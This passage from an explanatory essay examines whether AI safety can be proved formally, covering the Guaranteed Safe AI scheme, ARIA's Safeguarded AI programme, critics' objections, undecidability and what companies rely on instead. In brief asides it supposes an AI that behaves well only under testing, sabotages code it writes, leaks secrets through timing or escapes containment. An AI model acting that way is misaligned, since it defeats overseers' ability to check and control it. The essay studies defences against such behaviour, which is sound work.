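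They also expected that powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks, because language models look far too messy inside to verify. Networks would discover knowledge and methods, and AI tools would then rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. People would thus replace a general-purpose model with something they can prove safe, rather than prove the model itself safe. This plan depends on extracting what a network has learned, which researchers have managed for networks that find the largest of four numbers but not for anything like a modern language model.

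Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the really hard ones. AI systems have since become good at both, so that part of their forecast has held up well. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification. One example they thought quite easy to specify was that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That specification is easy to write because it leaves out how people get their credentials, so a program that meets it could still let in a thief with a stolen password.

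### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general scheme. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

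The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computation increases. The scheme works with any kind of AI, because the system can remain a black box if the verifier can show that its output is safe.

They think testing can't give enough confidence in the most dangerous systems. OpenAI tested its models for months, yet users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise tests and behave well only during them. They compare AI to bridges, citing figures that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. However, bridge engineers rely on approximate models, generous margins and inspections, not on proofs that a bridge will stand, so the comparison supports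 quantitative models better than it supports proofs.

A battery that helps to keep a power grid at 50 hertz (Hz) shows how the parts fit together. The grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose a small neural network reads the frequency every second and decides how fast to charge or discharge the battery. Let x be the current difference from 50 Hz. A very simple version of the three parts would be:

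- World model: the next x is x + f(x) + d. Here f(x) is the change that the battery makes, and d is the change from everything else, which can be anything between −0.05 and 0.05.
- Specification: x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5.
- Task for the verifier: prove that x + f(x) lies between −0.45 and 0.45 for every x between −0.5 and 0.5.

If the verifier succeeds, adding d can't take x past 0.5 in either direction. The next second begins within the limits, so the same argument applies, and the frequency stays within them as long as the world model is right. If the network did nothing when x was 0.48, the verifier would reject it, because the frequency could reach 50.53 Hz within a second. This check is an ordinary query for a neural network verifier, and it should be easy because the network has only one input.

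A real grid has thousands of changing quantities, and its safe region isn't a simple range, so engineers look for a certificate. This is a function that is at most zero in every starting state, is above zero in every forbidden state, and can never go from at most zero to above zero in one step. In the example, |x| − 0.5 is a certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs a British programme that funds such work, describes training a neural network to serve as the certificate when nobody could write one by hand.

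Engineers could ask a general-purpose model to design a better battery controller. If they installed the controller only when it came with a valid certificate, they would need a proof about the small controller but not about the model that designed it.

In the example's world model, the battery unrealistically never runs flat. If engineers add the battery's charge to the model, no controller can meet the specification, because d could be −0.05 every second until the battery is empty. They have to assume some limit on how long a shortage can last. That limit depends on weather, power stations and people's habits, and they have to base it largely on past records.

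Dalrymple and colleagues would include such doubts in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step per second, a year has about 31.5 million steps, so a 99% guarantee for a year requires an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. By the rule of three, engineers relying on records alone would need about 300 years of them without a violation of the world model. They can also use physics, so they wouldn't need that many years of records. But the evidence for ε has to come from outside the proof, and for rare events it has the same limits as any other testing.

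### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put this scheme into practice has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA (2025) described the programme's aim as building "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. The plan had three areas: mathematical tools, a machine-learning system that could use them, and applications. Nine teams received funding for the applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

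The programme then changed direction twice. In November 2025, just before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million to the mathematical tools. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so it no longer seemed worth paying a special team to develop abilities that ordinary models would soon have anyway.

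ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications in the physical world, such as energy networks and clinical trials, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they had since done so. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in May 2026 that countries had become less likely to agree in time to require a gatekeeper. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA cited a flaw in a security-hardened operating system that let attackers crash any machine just by connecting to it, and argued that AI was making such flaws easier to find and exploit.

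ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects to produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including systems for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Teams can still apply to join the projects. Applicants must state their assumptions and the attacks they expect, and a separate team will attack each verified system to find flaws the proofs did not rule out.

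The programme's reported results are mostly foundational. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled those chains mathematically. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work on certifying AI agents and on verified machine learning as still active, and several other theory projects as closed. ARIA has not reported a general-purpose model working behind a gatekeeper with a guarantee about its effects in the world.

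ARIA's stated reasons for the changes concerned speed and politics, so they aren't evidence that the original scheme can't work. But the changes did move the programme away from the hardest part of that scheme. A proof about a firewall, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration, needs a model of network messages, which is easier to build than the model of patients needed for a proof about a clinical trial.

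### Does the difficulty only move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs and has about a million users. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supported formal verification as one method among several but argued that its advocates in AI safety had claimed too much. Someone who offers a world model, a specification and a proof has to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the time this takes asking directly what could go wrong.

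The battery example suggests a partial reply, which is that moving the difficulty is useful when it ends up somewhere people know more about. The proof replaces the question of whether a neural network would keep a grid stable with the question of whether anything other than the battery could shift the frequency by more than 0.05 Hz in a second. Grid engineers have measurements and theory that bear on the second question, but almost nothing that bears directly on a table of weights.

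Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers has become the standard example of how hard safety may be to specify. Ensuring that a machine makes only DNA that is provably safe for humans would require a mathematical account of what any sequence could do to a person. Hatfield-Dodds said this was like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material already in humans does.

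Andrew Dickson made the fullest version of this argument in 2024. Dickson wrote that proofs are about systems of symbols and support conclusions about the world only as far as the symbols describe it. In 2022, scientists could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an infection can last for years. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's starting state. A scan of about one-millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a similar scan of a whole brain would produce more than a billion terabytes.

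Dickson also gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check that certain faults could not occur in its software, but nobody proved that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

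Advocates have made several replies:

- Known physics is complete enough. Omohundro argued that physicists already have exact laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. This is true of the laws, but nobody can calculate from them how a virus will affect a patient. Engineers mostly rely on higher-level models that they have fitted to experiments.
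- A world model can be deliberately vague. Dalrymple and colleagues would describe people by a set of possible behaviours and require safety for all of them, as the battery model does with d. This avoids predicting anybody. But if the set includes everything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer, hardly any answer is safe, and if it leaves some things out, someone has to justify the omission.
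- Dangerous AI would itself need good models. If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow. An attacker needs one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.
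- Every approach rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is a real advantage over an informal argument. It doesn't make the assumptions true.

Another defender of the proposals objected that Dickson had attacked an unnecessarily ambitious version of the DNA example. A synthesiser could instead refuse to make listed pathogens, for example by rejecting any order that contains 50 consecutive letters from a listed genome. This rule is short and precise, and a proof that the program follows it would be quite ordinary.

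The narrower rule is also much weaker. The genetic code usually has several three-letter spellings for each building block of a protein, about three on average, so a stretch of 17 blocks has roughly 100 million spellings. Someone could therefore order DNA for the same protein in a spelling that matches nothing on the list. A better rule would translate the DNA into protein before comparing it, and programmers could also prove that a machine follows this rule. But no list contains a pathogen that nobody has seen before, which is the main worry about AI-designed biology. Even with a proof that the machine follows the list, biologists would have to argue from evidence that the list is good enough.

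Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with modelling and specification, the harder parts. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026 and thought this would lead to a great many safety applications. AI did reach that level, and ARIA's programme has since concentrated on software, where good models already exist. So far, this fits Dickson's account of the bottleneck better than Omohundro's.

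### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle. They usually appeal to Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It implies that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

A related case shows why. No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a certain file. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new one that first runs P where it can't touch the file, then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file if and only if P finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell this for every P. If one could, somebody could write a program that finds out whether it will itself finish and then does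 the opposite.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies this to AI. "Alignment" here means behaving acceptably on every possible input. Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying it can have all three of these properties:

- It never certifies a misaligned system.
- It certifies every aligned system.
- It finishes in a time that grows only moderately with the system's size.

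The argument combines Rice's theorem with the proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have finite memory and precision. For these models, the obstacle is the NP-completeness result, which concerns only the worst case.

Agarwal adds a second argument that is supposed to hold even if verification were easy. Imagine a system that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ, and outputs 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only to inputs between those numbers, so tests that all miss that range can't tell them apart. But a verifier can read θ directly from the system's parameters and reject any system where it exceeds 0.05. The argument therefore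 restates the weakness of testing and doesn't establish a second barrier to proof.

Omohundro responds to undecidability by arguing that nobody needs to verify every program. People can design a program to be easy to verify, and a checker can reject any program without a valid proof. The checker will reject some safe programs, which gives up the second property on Agarwal's list, but programmers can rewrite those. Rice's theorem also applies to C programs and compilers, yet people have proved seL4 and CompCert correct.

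This is a complete answer for software that people or AI systems write with a proof in mind. It works less well for general-purpose models, because training selects their weights for performance, not ease of analysis. Certified training is the nearest equivalent to designing for proof, and it has made even small image classifiers much less accurate. The main difficulty, which the theorem does not explain, is that a checker for alignment would need a formal definition of alignment, and nobody has one.

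Older objections were broader still. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" general AI was feasible and pointed out that a later revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. This seems a smaller worry than leaving something out of the world model, since new physics has seldom changed what engineers expect of ordinary machines. The paper also quotes an intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. That claim was too strong, since verifiers have proved some narrow properties of large networks.

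### Three targets for a proof

People who disagree about "provably safe AI" are often talking about different things. A proof might concern the model's own behaviour, the software around it (including the programs that restrict it and the code it writes), or its effects in the world.

| Target | Example of a specification | How short and stable is it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's behaviour | It never gives harmful advice | No agreed wording | Robustness of small networks |
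| Permissions and isolation | The agent can't change files outside its folder | Short and seldom changes | seL4 |
| Code the model writes | The new program gives the same results as the old one | Short if something already defines the right results | CompCert |
| Effects in the world | The grid stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz | Short, but depends on a world model | Control of simple machines |

The first target is the furthest from being met. Verifiers can't handle the largest models, and even a perfect verifier would have no suitable property to check, because whether advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that a model never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of the weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

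Some narrow properties of a model's outputs are easy to specify, such as never printing a particular password. But a few lines of ordinary code can block that password whatever the model does, and a programmer can verify those lines. So where a proof about the weights would have a clear specification, developers often don't need one. (The model could still print the password backwards, which neither proof would rule out.)

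Permissions and isolation are much more promising targets for proof. The seL4 kernel already has a proof that programs can't change data without authorisation. The proof applies equally to a text editor and a hostile AI agent because it doesn't depend on the program's goals or abilities. The kernel's full specification is thousands of lines long, but it changes only when the developers change the kernel. An agent could still exploit flaws in the hardware, unproved code or a false assumption in the proof, and a capable agent would be better than most attackers at finding these weaknesses.

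A proof of isolation also covers only what the designer has forbidden. An agent is useful because it can send messages, query databases and change files, and it can do harm in the same ways. In the debate with Omohundro, a supporter of proof-carrying code described a program whose ordinary database requests together trigger an unknown fault in the database. To rule this out, the proof would have to describe all the software that the program might contact.

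Code that a model writes resembles CompCert when there is already a definition of what the code should do. CompCert's output must behave as the source program does, and the definitions of C and of processors change slowly. A cryptographic standard or an older version of a program can also define the correct behavior. The proof then protects users even if the model tried to sabotage the code, provided that the sabotage would violate the specification. If the specification didn't cover timing, a model could write code that gives the right answers but reveals a secret through how long it takes to run.

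Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ordinary code probably won't match learned systems at what they do best, so people will keep using them. Also, an AI that only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a loop that carries out each suggestion and prompts the AI for the next one.

Proofs about effects in the world cover the widest range. Engineers can write a short specification and a usable world model for a battery, a spacecraft or a braking car, but they have neither for a model that advises millions of people. A user also has to know that the proof is about the system in use. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it, so a valid proof could describe a different model. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, along with who should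 decide which risks a specification allows.

### What companies rely on instead

AI companies use tests, monitoring, expert judgement and evidence about what their most capable models can't yet do to argue that those models are safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports that set out this reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of them, including one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted version of that report in February and a revised one in March. This review is much like the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described for theorems, except that only a few people can see all the evidence.

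In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

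The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. Good behaviour in tests can mislead, because a misaligned model might behave well in order to pass. A proof of isolation would avoid both problems, since it would hold even for a model able and willing to do harm. It could therefore strengthen a safety case where the present evidence is poorest. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence among several, and says its quality depends partly on how well the verified formal model matches the system as built.

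A proof of isolation would help most with a model that needs little access. A company that uses a model to write its software and run its experiments has to let it change both, and the proof doesn't cover changes the model is allowed to make. The company still has to review that work, test it, or get a proof that it meets a specification.
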